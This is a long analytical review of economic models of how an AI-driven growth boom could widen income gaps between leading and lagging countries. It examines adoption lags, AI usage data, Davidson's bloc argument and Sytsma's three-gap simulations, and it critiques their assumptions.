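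The 15-year transition is a rough guess that allows a few years for software and AI research and about a decade more for power stations, factories, transport and regulation. The ten-year lag comes from Comin and Mestieri's gap of six to eight years between quick and slow adopters of digital technology, plus a few years for shallower use. He checks this against a tenfold cost disadvantage and a three-year halving time, which also give ten years. But he has no direct estimate of the disadvantage and first got the tenfold figure by working backwards from a ten-year lag, so the check adds little.

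Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter most for the final gap, after both economies have finished the transition.

| Change to the central scenario | Final gap |
|---|---|
| None | 4.95 |
| Lag of 5 years | 2.2 |
| Lag of 20 years | 25 |
| Machines take over only half of human tasks | 1.8 |
| Full automation brings growth of 10% | 2.2 |
| Full automation brings growth of 30% | 16 |

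A shorter transition would also make the early years worse for followers if their lag stayed at ten years. Latham-Proença calls the combination of a shorter transition and an unchanged lag strained, because the falling costs that speed up the leader's transition should also shorten the lag.

### Why poor countries would start late

The post gives four reasons for the lag. One is that AI is much better at thinking than at physical work. Banking, law, consulting and software make up a large part of American output, while Mali depends more on farming and mining, so the early gains would go mostly to the United States. The formula does not account for this reason because it assumes that both countries have the same mix of tasks.

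Machines are also expensive, and poor countries pay higher interest to borrow for them. A boom in rich countries would draw in capital from the rest of the world and push those rates up further. Where wages are low, as in Lilongwe, it makes sense for an employer to wait to buy machines even when finance is available.

The last reason is that AI needs other things in place, such as factories, reliable electricity and affordable internet access. China already has car factories full of robots, so a better robot can go onto an existing line. Zambia would have to build the factory first. *Unlocking the Potential*, an International Monetary Fund paper (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), reports that 78 per cent of firms in sub-Saharan Africa have routine power cuts, which cost them 8.4 per cent of their sales on average, compared with 5.2 per cent worldwide. In 2024, 38 per cent of Africans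 used the internet, compared with 68 per cent of people worldwide. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, five gigabytes of mobile data cost more than 15 per cent of an average person's budget in many poorer countries.

Even so, Africa has sometimes adopted technology very quickly. It skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones, and it has about 1.2 billion of the world's 2.1 billion registered mobile-money accounts. Schindler and colleagues also cite farming advice sent by text message, which has raised yields and incomes by more than 10 per cent. These services were cheap and needed little more than a basic phone. AI advice over the phone could spread in the same way, but a robot harvester needs finance, roads and mechanics.

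### Followers that never finish

The most serious objection in the Coefficient Giving post comes from Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas* and commented on a draft. He points out that many countries never completed earlier transitions. Electrification and effective use of computers are still incomplete across much of the world. Adoption usually stopped partway, and a fixed lag doesn't account for this. The few countries that caught up used low wages to break into export industries and reinvested what they earned. AI could remove that route by automating the low-wage work.

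Latham-Proença concedes that his assumption of full catch-up is "probably too optimistic", but he kept it for simplicity and says that dropping it would strengthen his case. If a follower's machines took over only half of human tasks, its growth would settle at 7.7 per cent while the leader grew at 18 per cent. The gap would then keep widening, doubling about every seven years for as long as the boom lasted, and shortening the initial lag would do little to stop it.

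Other critics doubt the boom itself. In the Forecasting Research Institute's scenario of rapid AI progress, AI experts expect growth of about 5 per cent a year in 2050, and economists expect less. With 5 per cent growth, a ten-year lag would produce a gap of only 1.35. Latham-Proença answers, correctly, that those forecasters don't assume full automation, but this means his result depends on that assumption. He also accepts that if AI automated only office work, poor countries could specialise in physical goods for export, and his argument would matter much less.

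People who expect a great deal from AI object that it could shorten the lag, for example if a Nigerian chemical plant that can't find chemical engineers used an AI instead. A boom in rich countries could also raise demand for poor countries' exports, or strict regulation could slow the rich countries down. Latham-Proença thinks each of these could help but none would be enough. He argues that automated factories would undercut garment makers in Ethiopia, leaving mainly minerals and tourism, and that competition between the United States, China and Europe discourages regulation. He offers no measurements to support these judgements about which forces are stronger.

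In his model, the gap closes by itself only if the boom fades, because the followers then still have growth to come. Some people instead think the gap would be a short interruption before everyone became rich. He thinks followers could outgrow the leaders during the boom only if growth came from ideas that anyone can copy for free, but in his scenario it comes from machines that someone has to buy and ship.

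### Who uses AI now

Microsoft (2026), the broadest comparison of AI use between countries, estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product (one that produces text, images or code on request) in the first three months of 2026. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 per cent, followed by Singapore with 63.4 per cent and Norway with 48.6 per cent. The United States came 21st with 31.3 per cent, even though most of the best-known models come from there, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

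The figures for poorer countries are lower. TechCentral reports 10.1 per cent for Nigeria and 8.7 per cent for Kenya. IT-Online reports 27.5 per cent for the Global North and 15.4 per cent for the Global South. An earlier edition by Microsoft (2026) reported 22.9 per cent for the North and 13.1 per cent for the South in the first half of 2025. The gap has grown from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points, but the North's figure has stayed at about 1.8 times the South's. At its recent pace, the South would take three and a half to five years to reach the North's current level. New technologies often spread faster after a slow start, so it could take less time.

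Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) explains that the company gets these numbers from Windows device logs of visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and its own Copilot, then adjusts for other devices, internet access and population. Someone who asks for a recipe therefore counts the same as someone who writes software all day. The data only partly cover Apple devices, and The Star reports that consolidated data were lacking for China. An earlier ranking in Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) put China at 15.4 per cent, but that figure is a weak basis for judging the main rival of the United States.

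Latham-Proença cites the IMF paper as evidence that poor countries lag in using AI. The Windows data behind the paper show about 30 per cent of people using AI in North America and 9 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. These data also come from Microsoft, so they do not independently confirm Microsoft's ranking.

### From use to output

Anthropic's data come closer to measuring work. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used samples of a million conversations with Claude models, which Anthropic sorted by occupational task and, in the later samples, by country. They estimated the hours each conversation saved and valued them at local wages. By February 2026 the time saved was worth 4.2 per cent of GDP in high-income countries, 0.6 per cent in middle-income countries and 0.1 per cent in low-income countries. High-income countries accounted for 96 per cent of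 the total value.

That is roughly a fortyfold difference between the richest and poorest groups, while North Americans are only about three times as likely as sub-Saharan Africans to use AI at all. The comparison is rough because the two datasets cover different products and groups of countries, but it suggests that most of the gap is in how much work people do with AI. In Tanzania, professional occupations employ fewer than 5 per cent of workers but account for nearly all of the estimated gains, while in the United States the gains also reach clerical and sales staff.

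These estimates have several weaknesses. Claude judged how long each task would take with and without AI. Fan and Nguyen scaled the results up from Claude to all AI services, so their worldwide total of $2.7 trillion a year could be anywhere from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. Their data leave out China and the automated use that companies build into their own software. An hour saved may not add an hour of output, because the worker may spend it on something less useful or the firm may have no more orders to fill. An older American survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which relied on workers' own reports, found a smaller saving of 1.4 per cent of all working hours.

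Surveys of firms cover production more directly. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Fan and Nguyen point out that such surveys can't show which tasks AI performs, so a firm that answers yes could be using it for anything from drafting advertisements to running a warehouse. They also cite parallel surveys in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which most firms reported no measurable effect on productivity or employment so far.

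In a survey described by eTrade for all, 86 per cent of education-technology companies and 38 per cent of professional-services firms in emerging markets used AI. In other traditional industries, the figure was between 3 and 20 per cent. It was lowest in sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East, though the United Arab Emirates leads Microsoft's ranking of individual users.

The leading country also has a long delay between the release of a model and its effect on output. If American firms took ten years to reorganise around AI and Kenyan firms took fifteen, the diffusion lag would be five years, even if both had the model from the day of its release.

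Schindler and colleagues estimate the productivity gain in each industry by multiplying the share of its tasks that AI can affect, the share of firms that adopt it, and the saving on each task. About four-fifths of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa have little exposure to current AI, compared with about 45 per cent in Europe. Under present conditions, they expect AI to raise productivity over ten years by 0.2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa and about 1 per cent in Europe. With the same models but faster adoption, wider use across industries and better infrastructure, the African gain could reach 2.1 per cent, about ten times as much. These estimates are smaller than Latham-Proença's because they include only savings on existing tasks and leave out machines that build machines.

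### Factories abroad that run on the leader's AI

A follower could also benefit from the leader's AI without copying it. In his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest, Davidson argues that AI would make thinking very cheap in the United States, and that cheap thinking is worth most when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. AI systems in American data centres would show German workers how to use their existing machines to build better ones, including robots. He expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States after human-level AI arrives, even if the United States has a large lead in AI. Production would then spread to other countries within months, while the models stayed in the United States.

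This works best for countries with plenty of factories and skilled workers, such as Germany, Japan or South Korea. An AI can tell a German machinist how to make a better gear, but a workshop in Zambia may not have the machine to make it. So Davidson's argument and Latham-Proença's can both be right, and the followers would split into those with an industrial base and those without one.

Low wages might bring some production to poorer countries for a time. If AI could plan and supervise but robots were still clumsy, a worker in Lilongwe with an AI supervisor could be good value. Latham-Proença concedes that poor countries could specialise in physical work in this case. Such production would need reliable power and transport from the start, and the advantage would end when robots became cheaper than the workers.

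Davidson also assumes that firms would accept the offer quickly. American AI companies would compete hard to sell to them, but German firms were among those that mostly reported no measurable effect from AI so far. Firms would still have to trust the instructions, meet safety rules and persuade their staff. The rewards would be much larger than today's, which should speed adoption, though nobody can say by how much.

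### Location, ownership and access

If production spreads to Germany, the income may not stay there. Davidson thinks German companies might capture most of the gains if several AI companies competed for their business, but that a single AI company could charge enough to take most of the gains itself. He leaves open whether American companies would then buy most of the world's factories.

Suppose a German factory adds $100 million of value a year, and AI raises this to $300 million before the factory pays for the AI. The table shows who gets the money in three cases, ignoring taxes.

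| Case | Factory's contribution to German GDP | German income | American income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing AI companies charge $20 million | $280 million | $280 million | $20 million |
| A single AI company charges $180 million | $120 million | $120 million | $180 million |
| An American company owns the factory, uses its own AI free of charge and pays $60 million in German wages | $300 million | $60 million | $240 million |

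In every case, the same machines make the same goods in the same town. German GDP is highest in the case where German income is lowest, because GDP counts value added inside the country regardless of who owns it, while an AI service bought from abroad is subtracted as an import. The former owners would have the money from selling the factory but would no longer share in its growth.

A German company could own its factory and keep most of the profit but still depend on an AI model that runs on American servers. Schindler and colleagues list dependence on foreign providers among the risks for sub-Saharan Africa, which has less than 1 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity. Davidson also asks whether American companies could instruct their AIs not to help foreign customers copy new technology. If they did, German engineers would run machines that they could not design or repair without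 American help.

If the leader cut off access, the factory would keep its buildings, its robots and whatever its staff had learned. But it would have to switch to the best AI it could run itself, such as an open-weight model four to eight months behind, if it had the chips. A country with no spare chips or electricity might lose most of the boom at once, even if it had been using the world's best AI until then.

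A ban would also hurt the leader, because American AI companies would lose a large part of their revenue, and Davidson expects Chinese companies to take some of their customers. The leader's threat is therefore most effective when nobody else sells AI of similar quality, which is also when its own companies could charge the most for continued access.

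## When a lead speeds up the leader's own growth

We get the lead factor 2^R by assuming that a follower eventually grows as the leader did, only later. That assumption fails if being ahead makes an economy grow faster. A country with more output could build more robots and pay for more research than its rival every year, so the gap could keep widening for as long as the boom lasted. Davidson makes a version of this argument in his essay for Forethought, and Sytsma models it in his RAND report.

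### Growth that rises with size

Davidson argues that after AGI a country could spend its output on robots and computers that do people's work, to produce even more output. That loop alone gives fast but steady growth, as in Korinek and Suh's model. Growth keeps accelerating only if technology also improves as the economy expands, for example because a larger economy can fund more research.

He illustrates the argument with a formula in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its output:

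Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k·Y₀·t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so it doubles whenever output doubles, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 150 and the follower with 100, and k is 0.0002. Both have the same AI from the first day, and they neither trade with nor copy each other.

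| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's output ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 3% | 100 | 2% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 214 | 4.3% | 125 | 2.5% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 375 | 7.5% | 167 | 3.3% | 2.25 |
| 30 | 1,500 | 30% | 250 | 5% | 6 |
| 33 | 15,000 | 300% | 294 | 5.9% | 51 |

The formula gives the leader infinite output four months after the last row, so it must break down before then. But the gap is large even before growth becomes implausibly fast.

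The follower in this example repeats the leader's path 16.7 years later, reaching an output of 150 after 16.7 years and 1,500 after 46.7 years. The lag comes entirely from its smaller size, since it had the technology from the start. The lag stays the same, but the leader grows by a larger and larger factor over 16.7 years. Davidson makes a similar calculation for a leader whose output is 50 per cent larger than the follower's. At today's growth of 3 per cent a year, the leader is 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, or a factor of 128, and the leader produces more than 99 per cent of the two countries' total.

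Under the formula, the leader's percentage lead over the follower grows in proportion to the leader's output. In the example, the lead is 50% at the start, 500% when the leader's output has grown tenfold, and 5,000% when it has grown a hundredfold.

In Davidson's formula, the growth rate doubles each time world output doubles, while in Roodman's best estimate of the historical pattern it rises by nearly half. With Roodman's slower acceleration and the same starting point, the leader would be about twice the follower's size after 30 years, rather than six times. The gap would still widen without limit, but later.

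### Why the leader needs half of world output

Davidson treats a trading bloc as one economy. Suppose everyone got AGI at once, all countries except the United States traded only among themselves, and their combined growth started at 3 per cent a year. American growth would start at 1 per cent under the formula, because American output is a third of theirs. After 30 years American output would be 43 per cent higher, but its share of world output would have fallen from 25 per cent to less than 5 per cent.

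A country therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson doubts that a smaller country could bargain its way past half, because the rest of the world would lose little by refusing a bad deal and the natural bargain would leave everyone's share unchanged. His argument requires the rest of the world to act together. In 2019, Kokotajlo argued against a similar view, that weaker projects would form coalitions against the leader.

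A leader could pass the halfway mark by adopting AI before the others. If the American share rose as Britain's did, it could reach 52 per cent or about 70 per cent, depending on the period used. Both shares are majorities, but their prospects under the formula are very different.

| Leader's starting share of world output | How much its output must grow before its share reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| 50.5% | 400-fold |
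| 52% | 96-fold |
| 60% | 16-fold |
| 70% | 6-fold |

The first row gives the share of world output held by the bloc Davidson has in mind. He puts the United States at 25 per cent, the European Union at 15, Japan at 4, Britain at 3, Canada at 2 and Australia at 1.5, for a total of 50.5 per cent. South Korea and Taiwan would add a little. Without Canada, the others on his list would no longer have a majority.

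The next objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Davidson answers that a fast-growing leader would soon recover from a sudden end to trade, but this argument depends on both sides losing the same share of their output. If a leader with 55 per cent of world output lost two-thirds of it and the rest of the world lost only half, the leader's share would fall to 45 per cent, and the rest would outgrow it. A leader that depended on Dutch and Taiwanese firms for its chips could easily lose a larger share of its output than the rest of the world.

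A leader with a clear majority might not have to stop trading. It could use the threat of stopping to get a deal that let it keep growing faster. Davidson finds both this and a gradual separation plausible, so the objection doesn't persuade him.

### Copying

He takes copying much more seriously, though his formula leaves it out. To add it, suppose each economy can use a fraction of the other's discoveries, so its growth rate depends on its own output plus that fraction of the other's output. The table starts from the same outputs of 150 and 100 and gives the gap once the leader's output has grown a thousandfold.

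| Fraction of the other's discoveries each economy can use | Leader's output ÷ follower's |
|---|---|
| None | 501 |
| Half | 11 |
| Nine-tenths | 1.8 |
| All | 1.5 |

The gap keeps widening unless the follower copies everything the leader learns, but it barely widens if the follower copies nine-tenths. This calculation fits Davidson's conclusion that a leader must work hard to block copying, because a leader that blocked only a tenth of it would gain almost nothing.

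Blocking copying is hard because private firms have no reason to do it. When an American firm sells a robot to a German one, both firms gain, and German engineers also learn how the robot works. That knowledge erodes America's lead, but neither firm bears the loss. The American government could ban such sales or charge for the knowledge they transfer, but Davidson thinks setting the right price on every sale would take remarkable coordination. A ban would shut out other democracies, which he expects many Americans to oppose. It would also have to cover factories abroad, where he expects most robots to be built.

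He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large and well-organised effort to stop technology from spreading, most likely by a group of allies. He says he is least certain about this part of his argument, because nobody knows how fast technology would spread after AGI or how hard a government would try to stop it.

### After the others have fallen behind

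Davidson's last objection is that people might refuse to join a bloc because it would set a precedent for excluding them later. If a hundred people had equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on until very few were left.

He gives several reasons why they might join anyway. They might take the risk, as people who stage coups do, or AI might let them make promises that nobody could break. He finds two other reasons more convincing. A bloc united by an ideology such as democracy may not expect to split, and a national government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. The last reason doesn't apply to an alliance, because nobody could force half the allies to stay. The objection is therefore strongest against the case Davidson thinks most likely.

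A lead that grows this way could still disappear later. Once technology reaches its limits, the leader stops growing and the followers catch up. Davidson thinks a leader could prevent this by claiming resources that others can't copy, above all in space, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output that took 90 per cent of the solar system's resources would keep its share after everyone else had the same technology. He leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of output could take more than 60 per cent of the resources.

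### Sytsma's three gaps

Davidson's formula has only one variable, total output. Sytsma follows three gaps between a leading bloc and a following one: x in the quality of AI technology, z in how widely each bloc uses it, and h in hardware such as chips and data centres. All three are natural logarithms, so a gap of zero means equality and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Each changes as follows:

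dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts from three months to two years and then fades. The term with τ applies only when z exceeds h, meaning the leader lacks the hardware to use as much AI as it wants. Learning then depends on h instead of z. The income gap is y, which equals x + z when hardware is ample and investment adjusts quickly.

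| Symbol | Meaning | Range Sytsma sampled |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap fades (negative) or feeds on itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 a year |
| λz | How fast the gap in use fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the leader's AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much of an income lead goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
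| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

With ample hardware and a technology gap that fades by itself, the leader still pulls away without limit if

βρ > λx·λz

The leader pulls away when βρ is greater than λxλz. βρ is the strength of the loop in which wider use improves the AI and better AI spreads its use, and λxλz is the strength of the fading. If both gaps fade at 0.2 a year, λxλz is 0.04. The leader then pulls away if β and ρ are both 0.25, because βρ is 0.0625, but its lead disappears if both are 0.15, because βρ is 0.0225. A technology gap that widens on its own always leads to divergence, because λx is then positive and λz is negative, so their product is below zero. Sytsma calls any self-widening lead a decisive economic advantage if the follower's policies can't restore the balance in time to matter.

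Because the gaps are logarithms, the ratio between leader and follower grows very quickly once they start to diverge. Each time the gap doubles, the ratio is squared, so a ratio of 1.5 becomes 2.25, then 5.1, then 26, then 657.

### The fading rate as a diffusion lag

The average diffusion lag is 1 divided by the fading rate. If λx is −0.14, the technology gap halves in five years, and each discovery takes about seven years on average to reach the follower. If the leader's technology keeps doubling every T years and there is no feedback from use, the logarithm of the gap settles at φ ÷ 0.14, where φ is 0.69/T. Converting this logarithm to a ratio gives the lead factor, 2^(L/T), with L equal to seven years. The simple formula is therefore a special case of Sytsma's model.

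Feedback that is too weak to cause divergence makes the lag longer. The effective lag is

L ÷ (1 − βρ ÷ (λx·λz))

If the feedback from lead to growth is half as strong as the fading of the lead, a seven-year lag acts like a 14-year lag. For a leader whose technology doubles every three and a half years, that raises the lead factor from 4 to 16. If the feedback is three-quarters as strong as the fading, the effective lag is 28 years and the lead factor is 256. The effective lag grows towards infinity as the feedback approaches the strength of the fading, and beyond that point no finite lag describes the gap.

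Scarce hardware changes the condition for divergence to βμ > λx·(λh + μ). The loop now runs from income to hardware, from hardware to wider use, and from use to better AI. Sytsma gives one set of illustrative values under which a lead lasts many years but eventually closes, with all three gaps fading at 0.15 a year, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With ample hardware, the same values would produce divergence, because βρ (0.08) exceeds λx·λz (0.0225).

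The hardware loop also depends on the leader reinvesting heavily. Sytsma's lowest value for μ, 0.003, corresponds to spending a few tenths of a per cent of GDP on AI infrastructure, about the level of global cloud spending in 2025. If the technology gap fades at 0.14 a year and the hardware gap at 0.2, β would have to exceed 9 to overcome this fading, which is far outside his range. At his wartime value of μ, with 10 per cent of GDP going into AI infrastructure, β need only exceed 0.14.

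### Four thousand simulated races

Few of these numbers have been measured, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table and ran the model for 20 simulated years. He did 500 runs for each combination of head start (three, six, 12 or 24 months) and speed at which investment adjusts (quick or slow), 4,000 in all.

The lead eventually faded in 20 to 24 per cent of the runs, depending on the case. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. That is an extreme outcome, since a leader that started level would have to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year for 20 years. In the remaining runs the gap was growing slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average about 30 per cent higher.

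The length of the head start had almost no effect on whether the lead faded, but it did affect how large the gap was by year 20. With fast investment, 46 per cent of runs reached a hundredfold gap with a three-month head start, compared with 62 per cent with a two-year head start.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 per cent, had a self-reinforcing technology gap. Of the rest, 80 reached it through the hardware loop and two through the loop between use and technology. In his summary, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about ten years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

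### How much the chosen ranges decide

Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in 62.5 per cent of the draws. Those runs all diverge by construction. Of the remaining 37.5 per cent, more than half converged.

About 2,500 runs would therefore have had self-reinforcing technology, and 78 per cent of them reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the other 1,500 or so. The headline range of 39 to 62 per cent mostly reflects how often the draws included that feedback. Someone who gave the feedback a one in ten chance of being real would expect a hundredfold gap in about 13 per cent of cases, and someone who gave it a one in two chance would expect one in 42 per cent.

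The upper limit of 0.50 is also weakly supported. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year, or doubles every six months, and supposes that automated research makes it improve four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress counts towards technology quality and that a quarter of the extra speed survives imitation. The extra speed is three times the original rate, so the result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or 0.53. If only a tenth of the extra speed survived, the limit would be 0.21.

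There is also a problem with Sytsma's use of this number for λ. If the leader's research runs faster than the follower's by a fixed margin, the gap grows by the same amount every year, which is what φ represents. The term λx describes a margin that grows with the gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Below that ratio, Sytsma's number understates how fast a constant margin would widen the gap, and above it, the model makes the gap widen faster and faster without any evidence that research behaves that way.

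### Catch-up that strengthens with the gap

Sytsma concedes in a note that his result would change if followers caught up faster the further behind they were. The gap would then be finite, though very large. It may not even be very large. Suppose a lead in technology feeds on itself, and followers catch up in the proportional way that Nelson and Phelps described, with an average delay of seven years. Leaving out the effects of use and hardware, the technology gap settles at these levels:

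| λx for small gaps | Gap in Sytsma's model | Gap with proportional catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Grows without limit | 2.7 |
| 0.25 | Grows without limit | 6 |
| 0.50 | Grows without limit | 13 |

These leads would still be large, but they are bounded. A thirteenfold lead is about five times the present gap between American and Chinese output per head. The difference between the proportional version and Sytsma's comes entirely from the assumption about copying. A follower with a tenth of the leader's technology grows at nine times the catch-up rate in the proportional version and at 2.3 times that rate in Sytsma's.

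The evidence doesn't clearly favour the optimistic version. Benhabib and Spiegel's logistic model, which caps the rate of catch-up, fitted their data better. With that cap, a self-reinforcing lead would grow without limit, sooner than in Sytsma's model. Rival blocs with good AI of their own are probably closer to the proportional case than Mali or Nepal were in 1960, but nobody has tested this for self-reinforcing leads.

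The model has other limits. It includes only two blocs, which don't trade with each other, and its rates stay constant for 20 years. It also assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and that AI systems do what their owners want. Sytsma presents the runs as what could happen under different assumptions, not as forecasts.

### Acting late

Sytsma also asked whether a follower could still stop the leader after falling well behind. He took the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, went back to when the gap was fivefold, and changed the parameters from then on. The strongest measures, which he calls full-stack denial, slow the leader's research, reduce what it learns from use, and make it harder to add hardware.

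| Measures begun at a fivefold gap | Hundredfold gap prevented, self-reinforcing technology | Hundredfold gap prevented, other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap in cases with self-reinforcing technology, it delayed the gap by 1.3 years on average. Measures that only limited how widely the leader's AI spread did much worse. Even the strong version of these prevented the gap in less than 1 per cent of cases with self-reinforcing technology and 19 per cent of the others. Starting earlier helped more than using stronger measures. Strong denial that began when the gap was smaller prevented a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of the cases with self-reinforcing technology.

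The gap between 11.5 and 92.8 per cent is partly due to the size of the measures. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can reverse the feedback only where λx starts below 0.06. Sytsma sampled positive values up to 0.50, and only about one in eight was below 0.06. Sytsma doesn't show that a real policy would have an effect the size of strong denial's. The 92.8 per cent figure also comes from only about 80 runs.

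To impose full-stack denial, the follower would also need to control something the leader couldn't replace, such as critical minerals or chipmaking machines. Today it is mostly the leader that restricts the follower's access to chips.

### Where the simple ratio still holds

The lead factor is a good guide if the leader's growth is fast but steady and the follower eventually joins the boom. *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the *Situational Awareness* series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, suggests that growth could reach tens of per cent a year and that the leaders' GDP would far exceed the laggards' within a decade. If the leader grew at 30 per cent a year and the follower stayed at 2 per cent, the leader would be ahead by a factor of 11 after ten years. If the follower joined the boom two years late, the factor would be about 1.6. Aschenbrenner's claim therefore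 holds only if the follower stays out for most of the decade or growth keeps accelerating.

The ratio also works for the early years of an accelerating boom. In the example built on Davidson's formula, the leader's advantage rose only from 1.5 to 1.7 in the first decade because neither economy was growing very fast yet. A constant lag and a slowly falling doubling time describe the gap well in those years, and the follower still has time to learn from the leader.

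With weak feedback, the ratio of lag to doubling time still works if the effective lag replaces the measured one. But lags measured in today's slowly growing world can't show how strong the loops between use, income and research would be in a boom. Two followers with the same measured lag of seven years could end up behind by factors of 4 and 256 if the second follower's leader learned more from using its own technology.
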